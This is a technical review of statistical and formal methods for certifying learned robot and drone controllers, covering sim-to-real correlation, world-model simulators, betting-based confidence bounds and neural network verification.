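*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators using five controllers, nine tabletop tasks, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The Spearman correlation between simulated and real rankings of the controllers averaged 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. VLA-Arena ranked the controllers in the same order as the real runs when the wording of the instructions changed, but its correlation was zero when lighting and image quality changed. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because each real success rate is based on roughly 50 trials and can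 easily be off by seven percentage points.

Briefly training the controllers on data from REALM raised REALM's correlation to 0.875. This may help a developer compare designs, but it is less useful for certification because the retrained network is no longer the one the operator planned to deploy.

Other results are similarly mixed. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), SIMPLER's ranking of five controllers had a Kendall correlation of 0.60 with their real-world ranking, meaning that eight of the ten pairs were in the right order. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.96 between results in a physics simulator and 752 real picking trials, with more uncertainty for opening and closing tasks, which had fewer real trials. *X2Real* reports a correlation of 0.96 on general manipulation tasks and 0.74 across all tasks.

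*DREAM* (2026) reports a real case similar to the invented Simulator 1. Its simulator, reconstructed from a real scene, ranked three controllers correctly on both tasks, with r at 0.98 and 0.99, but simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case. The correct ranking is also weaker evidence than it seems, since a random ordering of three controllers is right one time in six. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), which tests how well reconstructed scenes rank pairs of controllers, says of success counts that "matching their absolute values is outside this benchmark's claim."

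Comparing scores at the operator's level of safety would require far more real trials. A tester needs about 16,000 real landings per controller to measure a crash rate near 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is more than five times the 2,995 crash-free landings that would certify the drone without a simulator.

### Video models as simulators

Many of the newest simulators are world models, neural networks trained on video to predict what a robot's cameras will record after a given command. The controller receives the predicted images and outputs its next command, and the world model then predicts the images that follow. Developers don't have to program the shape and weight of each object, so new scenes take little work to create.

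In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict four camera views of a two-armed robot. The team tested eight versions of a controller on five tasks and validated the system with more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team then changed the background, added distracting objects or replaced the object to be moved. For the best version, the simulator predicted which changes would do the most harm, with an r of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. It again underestimated the success rates. Each run lasted only eight seconds, and people judged the generated videos.

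Other world models err in the opposite direction. *ProWorld* (2026) reports an r of 0.95 with real success rates over 12 combinations of controller and task. The best-fitting line is

generated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 points

On this line, a controller that always fails would appear to succeed about 10% of the time, and a perfect one about 93%. Two other world models had correlations of only 0.33 and 0.67 on the same 12 combinations, so a good result for one world model is little evidence that another will do well.

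*GroundedDream* (2026) tested two world models that overrated weak controllers the most, which made good and bad controllers look more alike. It gives one likely cause as training mainly on successful demonstrations, a problem shared by the walking simulators trained on a recording without falls. Adding recordings of failures helped ProWorld, lowering the start of its fitted line from 18 points to 10.5.

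World models also generate physically impossible events. In one of DeepMind's videos, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a baseline model that showed tasks as completed after the gripper had failed to grasp the object. *MiraBench* (2026) altered scenes so that the task should fail. One world model still showed success in 60% of its clips, and another in none.

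### Testing one learned system with another

Some of the highest correlations come from an easier test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an r of 0.983 over six controllers and 540 evaluations. Its world model received the first image and the controller's recorded commands, and predicted the remaining images. This tests well whether the model predicts the results of given commands, but the controller never had to react to a generated image. The test also can't be used for a drone controller that has never flown, because it has no recorded commands.

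A third network often decides whether the run succeeded. *WorldGym* uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to score videos from its world model. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) uses the same test environment and checks its judge on 48 real episodes, half of them failures. Even a judge that recognised all 24 failures could miss up to 12% of failures in general, at 95% confidence. Automatic judges can also be wrong in real tests. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 trials and found that their system had counted three failures as successes, an error of six percentage points, which is 60 times the operator's limit.

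The controller and the world model may also share blind spots, because they often learn from similar recordings. If neither was trained on strong gusts close to the ground, the controller may handle them badly and the world model may fail to show the consequences. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) points out that generative models can be confident far from their data, so the world model may give no warning.

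Such a simulator is better used to find failures than to count them, because once a real trial confirms a failure, the video model's error rate no longer matters. DeepMind's team generated scenes with hazards and looked for unsafe behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it when told to close the laptop. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

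## How can real-world trials correct a certificate from simulation?

An operator can usually run a few dozen real landings, but seldom thousands. Suppose the drone makes 30 real landings, in conditions drawn at random from the declared mix, and all 30 are safe. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the crash rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. The operator can also simulate millions of landings. Several methods combine the two kinds of evidence, and they differ mainly in what they assume about the simulator.

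### Assuming a limit on the gap

The simplest approach is to state in advance how much worse reality can be than the simulator. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, assume that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most some amount g. If k of n simulated runs fail, their upper bound on the real failure rate is

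q̄ = U(k, n) + g

where U(k, n) is the Clopper–Pearson bound on the simulated rate. Real trials do not appear in the formula, so the guarantee is only as good as g. For the drone, g has to be below 0.1 percentage points, or no number of simulated landings can bring the bound under the limit.

Leaving g out has a large effect even when the gap is tiny. Suppose a tester assumes no gap and certifies the drone after 2,995 crash-free simulated landings. A controller that crashes in 0.06% of simulated landings and 0.11% of real ones breaks the operator's limit, but it has a 17% chance of passing instead of the intended 5%. With the same real crash rate but crashes in only 0.01% of simulated landings, the chance is 74%. With a million simulated landings, either controller would almost certainly pass, because the bound would settle just above the simulated rate. Vincent and colleagues note that a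 more precise bound is more sensitive to a gap. They recommend adding an explicit allowance for the gap instead of choosing a looser bound and hoping it covers the difference.

Vincent and colleagues tested the allowance on Ant, a four-legged robot in MuJoCo. They computed bounds with one amount of random variation in the robot's starting state, then changed that amount to create a gap between the simulation and the "real" robot. Whenever the failure rate rose by no more than the allowance, the bound held with at least the stated confidence. The allowances went up to 15 percentage points, 150 times the operator's limit. The team could check them only because the "real" robot was also simulated.

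The same approach works for continuous measures such as touchdown speed. The value-at-risk at 99.9% is the speed that 99.9% of landings do not exceed. To bound it while allowing for a gap of up to 0.05 percentage points, the tester bounds the 99.95% level in simulation. That takes at least 5,990 simulated landings. With exactly 5,990, the bound is the highest speed among them.

Chen and Weng point out that this kind of certificate is tightest when the assumed gap equals the true one. A simulator therefore suits this method if the tester knows its gap. One that is always 0.03 points too optimistic serves nearly as well as an exact one. But the gap is hard to measure. Akella and colleagues measured discrepancies instead of assuming them, though only over short stretches of motion, and after 30 safe landings the gap could still be as large as 9.5 points.

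### Paired trials

If the real trials can be repeated in simulation, they can correct the simulator's average directly. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. The tester draws n + N situations from the declared mix, simulates all of them, picks n at random and runs those in reality too. If Yᵢ is the real score in a situation and fᵢ the simulated one, the estimate of the real average is

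μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n+N)) Σ fᵢ

where the first sum covers the n paired situations and the last covers all n + N. The first term is called the rectifier. Suppose that a robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated situations. In the 60 that the tester also ran for real, it succeeded 88% of the time in simulation and 80% in reality. The rectifier is then −8 points and the estimate is 82%.

SureSim's statistics come from prediction-powered inference, a method for combining many machine-learning predictions with a few careful measurements. Astronomers, for example, can use it to combine a vision model's labels for a huge set of galaxy images with a few labels from human experts. SureSim's guarantee requires scores within known limits, situations drawn independently from the declared mix, and a fixed rule for turning each real situation into a simulated one. It does not require an accurate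 simulator. It also holds for small samples, whereas many statistical intervals are exact only as the sample grows without limit.

The benefit depends on how well the paired scores agree. With very many simulated runs, the variance of the estimate approaches

Var(Y − f)/n = (σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f)/n

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and ρ is their correlation. Real trials alone give σ_Y²/n, so the simulator helps only if ρ is greater than σ_f/(2σ_Y). When the two scores vary equally, that threshold is 0.5. A constant error does no harm, since the rectifier removes it. A simulator that always predicts a touchdown 0.2 metres per second too fast would be perfect for this purpose.

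Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. Each test used 60 paired evaluations and gave 90% confidence intervals. In one test, they measured how well a controller trained to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. The paired results had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated evaluations reduced the average interval width from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, a reduction of 14.4%. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would take to get an interval that narrow from real trials alone.

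The other controller was π₀, a general-purpose robot model fine-tuned on seven objects. With four starting positions for the object, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.59, and the method needed over 20% fewer real trials. Without the fourth position, which was harder both in simulation and in reality, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the benefit disappeared, even though the robot, controller and simulator were the same. The simulation distinguished the hard position from the easy ones, but it did not predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy ones. A tester therefore has to measure the correlation on the mix of situations that the certificate will cover.

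More simulation cannot make up for a weak correlation. Badithela and colleagues reused their simulated objects to reach 50,000 evaluations, but the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000, at the width set by the 60 pairs. The additional simulated objects came from public libraries because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. The researchers removed objects unlike the real ones, but filtering by category and shape cannot guarantee that both sets come from the same distribution, as the theorem assumes.

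Control variates, an older technique that also uses paired trials, scale the simulator's contribution according to the observed correlation. This can save more trials, but Badithela and colleagues explain that the version recently applied to self-driving cars does not guarantee its stated confidence in small samples. It puts an estimated variance into Chebyshev's inequality, which holds only for the true variance or a larger value. In their test, which compared two simulators, the intervals contained the true average less often as the number of simulated runs increased. The problem is extreme for rare crashes. After 30 crash-free landings, the estimated variance is zero, so the formula would put the crash rate at exactly 0%, with no uncertainty. Chen and Weng describe a successor, X4Val, which replaces the paired simulation with a learned prediction, but its guarantee holds only in the limit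 of many trials.

A more basic problem with pairing for crashes is that a crash score is 0 or 1, so a useful simulator has to crash in the same landings as the real drone. Matching the overall crash rate is not enough. If the real drone crashes at the operator's limit rate, 30 real landings have a 97% chance of including no crash, so the tester would learn almost nothing about whether the simulator crashes in the right landings.

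### Betting on the next landing

Chen and Weng's method uses only the real trials as evidence, without pairing them with simulated ones. The simulators just help the tester place bets on the real trials' outcomes.

To test a candidate value μ for the crash rate, imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against μ before each real landing. Let y_t be 1 if landing t ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The wealth then changes as follows:

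M_t(μ) = M_{t−1}(μ) · ( 1 + λ_t(μ) · (y_t − μ) )

The stake λ_t(μ) is positive if the gambler expects more crashes than μ implies, and negative if the gambler expects fewer. It must lie between −1/(1−μ) and 1/μ so that wealth never falls below zero. If μ is the true crash rate, y_t − μ averages zero and no stake can produce an expected gain. By Ville's inequality, the gambler's wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester keeps a separate account for every value of μ and rejects each value whose account reaches 20. The certificate is the interval that spans the remaining values.

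A gambler who stakes too little takes a long time to reject a false value, and one who stakes too much can lose nearly everything on a single unexpected outcome. The ideal stake depends on the true mean and variance, which nobody knows. An existing method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas estimates them from the outcomes so far, which gives little to go on in the first few trials. Chen and Weng use a bank of K simulators instead, each of which supplies a predicted mean μ_k and variance σ_k². Before each real trial, the program averages these predictions, weighted by its current trust in each simulator, to get m_t and v_t. It then sets the stake to

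λ_t(μ) = κ(m_t − μ) / ( v_t + (m_t − μ)² )

and cuts it back if it falls outside a range slightly narrower than the legal one. The constant κ, at most 1, controls how aggressive the bets are. After the trial, the program updates every account and adds to each simulator's score the logarithm of the probability density that a normal curve with mean μ_k and variance σ_k² gives to the outcome. A simulator's trust is proportional to the exponential of its total score times a learning rate η.

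Suppose the simulators predict that the drone crashes in 0.05% of landings. For a candidate crash rate of 10%, the formula with κ = 1 gives a stake of −9.6. The most negative stake allowed is −1.11, so the program bets almost the maximum on a safe landing.

The normal curve is a crude description of a score that is almost always 0. With η = 1, one safe landing raises trust in a simulator that predicts a 0.1% crash rate about tenfold relative to one that predicts 10%. The simulators' predicted chances of a safe landing, 99.9% and 90%, justify a factor of only 1.11. A single crash then reduces trust in the more optimistic simulator to almost zero. These swings could lead to poor stakes for the drone, although a smaller η reduces them.

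Poor stakes cannot invalidate the certificate. The program fixes each stake before the outcome is known, so the expected change in wealth at the true value of μ is zero, regardless of the stake or the simulators used to choose it. A bad simulator can only delay the rejection of false values. The real trials must still be independent draws from the declared mix, and the score must lie within known limits.

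Ville's inequality also covers the whole history of each account, so the certificate is anytime-valid, meaning the tester may check the interval after every landing and stop once it is narrow enough. A fixed-length test does not allow this.

Chen and Weng also worked out that a good bank of simulators should contain at least one whose mean and variance are close to the real ones. Adding more simulators does little harm, because the penalty for having to find the best of K simulators grows only with log K. If one simulator clearly fits the real outcomes best, trust shifts to it quickly and the stakes improve sooner. A bank can consist only of guesses about the mean and variance, because no simulator has to predict the outcome of an individual trial.

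### How much the bets gain

The experiments covered made-up distributions and three robots. A Unitree G1 humanoid followed joystick commands while a motion-capture system measured its errors. The other two tests replayed recorded results. One used 48 runs from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which a mobile robot arm located targets. The other used trials in which a swinging 500-gram steel ball struck a four-legged Unitree Go2.

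The betting certificates were on average 51.6% narrower than those from nine other methods. The reduction was 32.26% with at most 30 real samples, and 10% with at most ten. These averages leave out SureSim, which applied only to the humanoid test, and the t-test and z-test, which lack a coverage guarantee here, although the t-test sometimes gave narrower intervals. The averages also combine methods that give wide intervals with methods that give narrow ones, so the improvement over the best of the nine is probably smaller. With a deliberately biased bank of seven simulators, the average reduction was 22.9%, with a spread of ±60%, which suggests that the biased simulators sometimes made the intervals wider.

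These figures provide limited evidence about physical simulation. The two replayed tests had no matching simulator, so Chen and Weng used banks of simple probability distributions. The gains in those tests came from better bets. The humanoid test used a physical simulator in three versions with different settings. Overall, the simulator performed about as well as much larger banks of made-up distributions, and its intervals narrowed faster in the first trials.

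### What 30 safe landings can show

None of these tests involved failures as rare as the operator's. To see what betting can do for the drone, suppose that the simulators are excellent and the gambler always makes the largest legal bet on a safe landing, λ = −1/(1−μ). Each safe landing then multiplies the wealth by 1/(1−μ). Against a crash rate of 10%, 30 safe landings turn 1 into 23.6, so the tester rejects 10%. Against 9% they give only 16.9, so 9% remains possible. The boundary is where

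(1−μ)^(−30) = 20, or μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

This is the same bound that the 30 landings gave without any simulator. The simulators can help the gambler reach it but cannot lower it.

After 30 safe landings in a row, no method whose guarantee holds for every simulator can certify a crash rate below about 9.5%. This limit applies to both SureSim and betting. Suppose a method certified a crash rate below 9.4% after 30 safe landings and favorable simulation results. A controller that really crashes in 9.4% of landings has a 5.2% chance of making 30 safe landings in a row. If the simulation results for that controller were favorable but wrong, the method would issue a false certificate more than 5% of the time. Vincent and colleagues make the related point that, in tests without a simulator, no method can improve on the Clopper–Pearson bound unless it adds a random draw of its own to the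 result.

To get from 9.5% down to 0.1% without trusting the simulator, the operator needs at least 2,995 real landings. Achieving that minimum requires staking all the wealth on every landing, so a single crash reduces the wealth to zero permanently. An operator who stakes half the maximum needs about 5,990 safe landings, but a crash only halves the wealth, and about 1,390 more safe landings make up for it. The extra landings may be worthwhile for a test that can continue after a crash and be stopped at any time.

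With only 30 real landings, the operator has to choose an assumption about how far the real crash rate can exceed the simulated one. If the real rate is assumed to be at most 0.05 percentage points higher, the certificate requires 5,990 crash-free simulated landings. If it is assumed to be at most ten times as high, the certificate requires about 30,000, which still take less than a minute to simulate at a million steps a second. The second assumption allows for a simulator that makes landing too easy in general, but it fails if the simulator leaves out a cause of crashes.

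The real landings are only a weak check on the assumption. If the true crash rate were 10%, the chance of at least one crash in 30 landings would be 96%. At 1% it would be 26%, and at 0.2%, twice the operator's limit, only 6%. Thirty landings are likely to expose a badly wrong simulator, but they would nearly always miss errors of the size that matters for the certificate.

### Judging a new controller from an old one's flights

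An operator whose drones are already in service can also use data recorded from their real flights. Tangri and Calliess do this in Dejavu, a method for deciding whether a new controller, trained in simulation, may replace one that is already operating safely. The decision uses only the recorded runs of the current controller, known as the incumbent, and the new controller does not fly until it has passed.

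The calculation relies on importance weights. Suppose that in some situation the incumbent brakes hard with probability 20% and the candidate with probability 30%. A recorded step in which the incumbent braked hard in that situation then counts 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 times. The product of these ratios up to step t is the weight ρ_t. If c_t is the cost at step t, the weighted total Σ γ^t ρ_t c_t, averaged over the incumbent's runs, equals the candidate's expected cost exactly. The physics is the same for both controllers and cancels out of the ratio, so the calculation needs no simulator.

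The incumbent has to take, at least occasionally, every action the candidate might take. A network that always gives the same command in the same situation doesn't do this. For the drone, the operator would have to add random variation to the incumbent's commands and record the probability of each command.

The weights have no upper limit, but a betting certificate requires scores within a known range, so Dejavu clips each cumulative weight at a maximum (e, or about 2.72, in the experiments). It runs a betting test on the clipped totals as records come in, adds an allowance for costs beyond the recorded horizon, and promotes the candidate once the upper bound falls below the cost limit.

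Clipping makes the candidate look safer than it is, because it reduces the weight of the runs that the candidate would produce much more often than the incumbent. It lowers the average weight at any step from 1 to what Tangri and Calliess call the retained mass. They prove that the missing mass, the shortfall from 1, limits how much cost clipping can hide. Clipping the ratio at each step, as some well-known learning algorithms do, would be worse, because high and low ratios could no longer offset each other. The resulting error can also grow with the extra cost that the candidate adds, which the test is meant to detect.

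The guarantee assumes that costs stay within known limits, that the cumulative weights never exceed the clipping level, and that the initial controller is safe or has passed a test on its own real runs. It also assumes that the recorded runs are independent and that the real dynamics do not change. Finally, nobody may train or choose the candidate using the incumbent's records or the results of earlier tests on those records. An engineer who adjusts the next candidate because an earlier one failed breaks this last assumption.

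### An error budget for endless updates

Development teams usually update a controller more than once, and each further test adds another chance of approving an unsafe one. Earlier tests of this kind, such as the high-confidence policy improvement that Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, fix the amount of data in advance, and their guarantee applies to each test separately.

Tangri and Calliess instead spread a single error budget over all future tests. In their experiments, this budget was 7.5%, with a separate 2.5% for the chance that the initial controller was unsafe. Half of the 7.5% becomes available for the first incumbent, a sixth for the second, a twelfth for the third, and so on, so the total never exceeds 7.5%, however many updates follow.

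Dejavu also reuses the budget from tests that candidates pass. The first incumbent's share is 3.75%. Half of this goes to the first candidate's test, and the rest is reserved for later candidates in case that one fails. If the first candidate passes, its 1.875% moves to the first test against the new incumbent, raising that test's allowance to about 2.7%. This reuse is valid because a test can make a false approval only when the candidate is unsafe. If the promoted candidate was safe, its test used none of the budget, and if it was unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed and later tests cannot make it fail again. During an unbroken run of promotions, the allowance per test approaches 4.8% instead of shrinking to zero.

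If a candidate fails, the next one can be tested on the same recorded runs, provided that the allowances for all tests against the current incumbent were fixed before recording began. Promoting a candidate requires a new set of records, because the new incumbent makes different choices.

### Why the candidate should stay close to the incumbent

Small differences between two controllers multiply over the hundred steps of a landing. Suppose both add the same amount of normally distributed noise to each command, and the candidate's average command is shifted by a fixed fraction of the noise's standard deviation. If the shift is 3%, clipping at 2.72 removes about 0.005% of the probability mass by the end of the landing. At 5%, it removes 0.7%, which could hide a crash rate seven times the operator's limit. At 15%, it removes nearly a third. Raising the clipping level reduces this loss but widens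 the range of possible scores, so the test needs more data.

Even for a candidate that never crashes, Tangri and Calliess's lower bound comes to about 16,300 recorded landings for a 0.1% limit, more than five times the 2,995 landings a direct test needs. This assumes that a crash counts once per landing, so the clipped scores range from 0 to 2.72, and that the full 5% error allowance is used on one test. But the incumbent makes these landings in ordinary service, without exposing anyone to an untested controller. A fleet that makes 1,000 landings a day would record enough in 17 days.

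For these reasons, Tangri and Calliess penalize differences from the incumbent when they train a candidate in simulation. For Dejavu, a good simulator produces candidates that are close to the incumbent and comfortably below the cost limit. A poor simulator produces candidates that need more data to pass or never pass, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

The experiments with Dejavu covered three tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot navigating around hazards, and a small grid with icy tiles to avoid. The candidate controllers for each task were trained in a simulator that was deliberately too optimistic. Over 20 repetitions per task, Dejavu stayed within its lifetime error limit and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. High-confidence policy improvement was safe but hardly improved the controller. SPiDR, which trains cautiously over a range of simulators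 and deploys without a test, was also safe after it was tuned on the target environments. Constrained policy optimization, which learns directly in the real environment, earned the most reward but often broke the cost limit.

The "real" environments in these experiments were also simulated. The assumption about clipping did not hold, since the average retained mass was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 on the three tasks. The good safety record is therefore evidence that the method tolerates some clipping on such tasks, a case the theorem does not cover. Twenty repetitions are few for checking a 10% error limit, because even 20 without a violation would only show that the error rate is below about 14%. On the running task, Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million steps in the target environment, as many as in 96,000 drone landings.

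An operator with a large fleet and a trusted controller could use this approach to approve a series of small improvements. The operator cannot use it to approve the fleet's first controller, because there is no earlier controller to learn from. Approving the first one requires real landings with that controller, or an assumption about the simulator.

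## How much of the state space must the tests cover?

A test of the average crash rate doesn't have to cover the state space. The 2,995 crash-free landings that would certify the drone pass through about 300,000 states, which occupy at most one in three million cells of a trillion-cell grid. The certificate is still valid because it only concerns how often landings drawn from the declared mix end in a crash. But a guarantee for every starting state requires either checking the whole space or knowing enough about the dynamics for a few checks to suffice.

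### What an average permits

A controller can meet a limit on its average crash rate and still crash every time in one particular place. Suppose one landing pad in 2,000 has a mirrored surface that the drone's vision system misreads, and every landing there ends in a crash. The overall crash rate is 0.05%, which is within the operator's limit, but the rate for that pad's owner is 100%. The average also holds only if nobody deliberately creates the conditions for a crash, and a vandal who discovered this flaw could do so at any pad with a sheet of foil.

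A worst-case guarantee rules out such failures, and a single counterexample refutes it. But the guarantee normally holds only up to an assumed wind limit, so the operator also needs to know how often the wind exceeds that limit. If that happens in 0.2% of landings, the proof does not cover those landings, and their share is twice the permitted crash rate.

### Ten cells on each of twelve variables

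The direct way to check every state is to lay a grid over the state space. Dividing each of the drone's twelve variables into ten intervals gives 10¹² cells. Simulating one landing from the centre of every cell takes 10¹⁴ steps in total, or about three years at a million steps a second.

These landings test only the centres of the cells. To cover the points between them, the tester needs a Lipschitz constant, the same kind of limit on sensitivity that converts a simulator's position errors into changes in crash risk. Let m(x) be the safety margin of a landing that starts in state x, such as the difference between the touchdown speed and the speed that would break the drone. If m has Lipschitz constant L and every state lies within a distance r of a tested one, then

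m(x) ≥ m(nearest tested state) − L·r

With each variable scaled to run from 0 to 1, the corner of a cell is 0.05 × √12, or about 0.17, from its centre. If the smallest margin in the tests is 0.5 metres per second, L can be at most 2.9. This means that moving one variable across its range, such as from the lowest to the highest starting height, may change the touchdown speed by no more than 2.9 metres per second. If L is ten times larger, the cells must be ten times narrower. There would then be 10²⁴ cells, and the landings would take about three trillion years.

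The tester also has to know L. The steepest slope among the sampled states gives only a lower bound, since the slope may be steeper between them. There may be no finite L at the edge of a platform, where a one-centimetre difference in position determines whether the drone touches down or falls past.

All this assumes still air. The gust at each step is another variable, and even three possible gust strengths give 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, different landings from every cell.

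### When structure replaces coverage

For some systems, a known regularity in the dynamics makes nearly all of these checks unnecessary. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Freeway traffic is a standard example, because in the usual model extra cars on one stretch never lead to fewer cars on another. In a monotone system, the highest outcome for a box of states comes from its top corner, where every variable is at its maximum. If states are unsafe when they exceed some threshold, such as a critical traffic density, checking that corner covers the whole box.

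They combine this with a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns each state a number. With thresholds γ ≤ δ < η, it must satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ γ for every starting state
- B(x) ≥ η for every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ δ, then B is still at most δ at the next step

If B starts below δ, it therefore stays below η in a run of any length. Alavi and colleagues prove that a monotone system with this kind of unsafe set is safe exactly when it has a barrier certificate that is itself monotone. Checking such a certificate takes only two corners per cell. They train a neural network as B and stop once the conditions hold at all these corners.

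The number of simulator queries the new method needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. A network of 13,659 coupled oscillators took 13,666 queries and 13 minutes. On a population model with two variables, the new method used nine samples, while an earlier method based on Lipschitz constants used a million. With three variables, the earlier method did not finish within 12 hours.

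The guarantee covers every state, but the engineer has to know from the physics that the system is monotone, because the simulator queries do not establish it. A quadrotor isn't monotone, because tilting either left or right reduces its lift. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which in effect tracks an upper and a lower bound for each variable. But the bounds can drift apart over a run and may then be too loose to prove anything.

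### How a program proves something about a neural network

Formal verification uses the network's weights and equations for the drone instead of test runs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one of the leading tools does this.

The engineer states the property as an inequality, F(x) > 0, that must hold throughout a box of states. The program encloses each nonlinear operation in F, such as a neuron's activation, between two straight lines, one below it and one above. Combining the lines gives a linear function that lies below F everywhere in the box, and its minimum is easy to compute. If the minimum is positive, the inequality holds for all the infinitely many states in the box. If not, the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on each piece, because the lines fit better over smaller pieces. It also searches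 for counterexamples. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

This takes fewer pieces than a uniform grid, since large boxes are enough wherever the margin is wide. It also needs no separate Lipschitz constant. But in bad cases the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The bounds can also be loose because of how a formula is written. If x lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two appearances of x as unrelated. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives an example of a proof that requires a certain quantity never to be positive. The proof fails with one formula for that quantity, which gives an upper bound of 1.5, but succeeds with an equivalent formula, which gives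 an upper bound of exactly 0.

### Reachable sets, Lyapunov functions and barriers

The most direct property to prove is that the drone can't crash within 100 steps. The program starts with a box of initial states, computes a box that contains every possible next state, and repeats. If none of the 100 boxes contains a crash state, every landing from the initial box is safe. But each box is a little too large, and the excess carries over into the next one. If every step makes the box 5% too wide and nothing shrinks it again, the last box is 131 times too wide.

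With a Lyapunov function, the program has to check only one step from each state instead of following the whole run. The function, V, is similar to energy. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, for example by at least 5%. If the program proves this for all states in a region where V is below some level, and also proves that one step can't take the drone outside the box under study, then the drone stays in the region forever and approaches the target. A barrier certificate requires less, since the drone must avoid the unsafe states but need not approach a target.

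Both methods can allow for wind if it has a known limit. If, in each step, a gust adds at most 1 to V and the controller removes at least 5% of V, then V can never rise from below 20 to above 20, because at 20 the controller removes at least as much as the gust adds.

Gusts that follow a normal distribution have no upper limit, so no proof can exclude every crash. A certificate can instead bound the crash probability, using a function that is never negative, is at least 1 in the crash state, and has an expected value that never rises from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, which also underlies the betting certificates, the chance of a crash from any state is at most the function's value there. A value of 0.001 or less at every starting state would prove that the controller meets the operator's limit from each one, which is much stronger than proving it on average. Kong and colleagues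 note that neural certificates of this kind require dividing the state space into cells, whose number grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### How large a system can these proofs handle?

Complete proofs for learned flight controllers still cover far fewer than twelve variables. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained controllers together with Lyapunov functions and tried to verify them with α,β-CROWN. Proofs for systems with two variables took three or four seconds, compared with two minutes to eleven hours with an older solver. The proof for a cart balancing a pole, which has four variables, took 21 hours. For a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane, which has six variables, they could prove only that it never leaves a particular region, and this took 58 hours.

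No proof succeeded for the full quadrotor with twelve variables. More than a million simulated flights from random states in the claimed region all reached the target, which puts the failure rate from such states below about 0.0003% at 95% confidence. But longer searches often found states where the Lyapunov function did not decrease. These states don't necessarily lead to a crash, since the function may rise briefly on the way to the target, but any one of them invalidates the proof. A controller can therefore have excellent evidence that it meets the average standard without any evidence that it meets the worst-case standard.

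Harapanahalli and colleagues got further by proving a different property. Their quadrotor model has ten variables, and the controller is a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They proved that the closed-loop system is contracting throughout a large region, which covers speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis and tilts up to 22.5 degrees. Contracting means two flights under the same controller approach each other at a guaranteed rate, provided they and the shortest path between them stay inside the region. Training and proof together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The program divided the region into only 100 pieces and checked 1,024 corner cases for each, whereas a grid with ten cells per variable would have 10¹⁰ cells.

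This is an advance in scale, but it doesn't rule out a crash. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave it to future work to prove that flights stay inside the region and to enforce limits on the commands. Some flights in their simulations left the region, although the controller brought them back. The guaranteed rate is also slow for a landing. At 0.1 per second, the distance between two flights shrinks by only 28% over 100 steps (3.3 seconds).

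Benchmark problems for computing reachable sets are getting closer in size to those for a real drone. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses a linear quadrotor model with six variables and a controller with two layers of 32 neurons. A test problem in *Closing the Loop* (2026) has all twelve variables, three layers of 64 neurons and 50 steps. In that problem, the drone can start at different positions and speeds, but it is always exactly level and not rotating at the start.

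These controllers all receive the drone's state directly, whereas the landing network of Sun and colleagues relies on a target mask taken from the camera image. To verify that network, an engineer would need equations for the mask, including any errors in it, that the vision system produces in every state.

Any such proof is also about a model of the drone. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so that more verification tools can handle the problem. A successful proof shows that a controller is stable when connected to that network. As with any simulated test, applying the result to a real quadrotor requires a bound on the model's error.

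### Verifying a region of starting states

A tester can mark out a region of starting states and test the controller on random starts from it, which is a middle option between a full proof and a single average over the declared mix. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) enlarge such a region step by step while training the controller.

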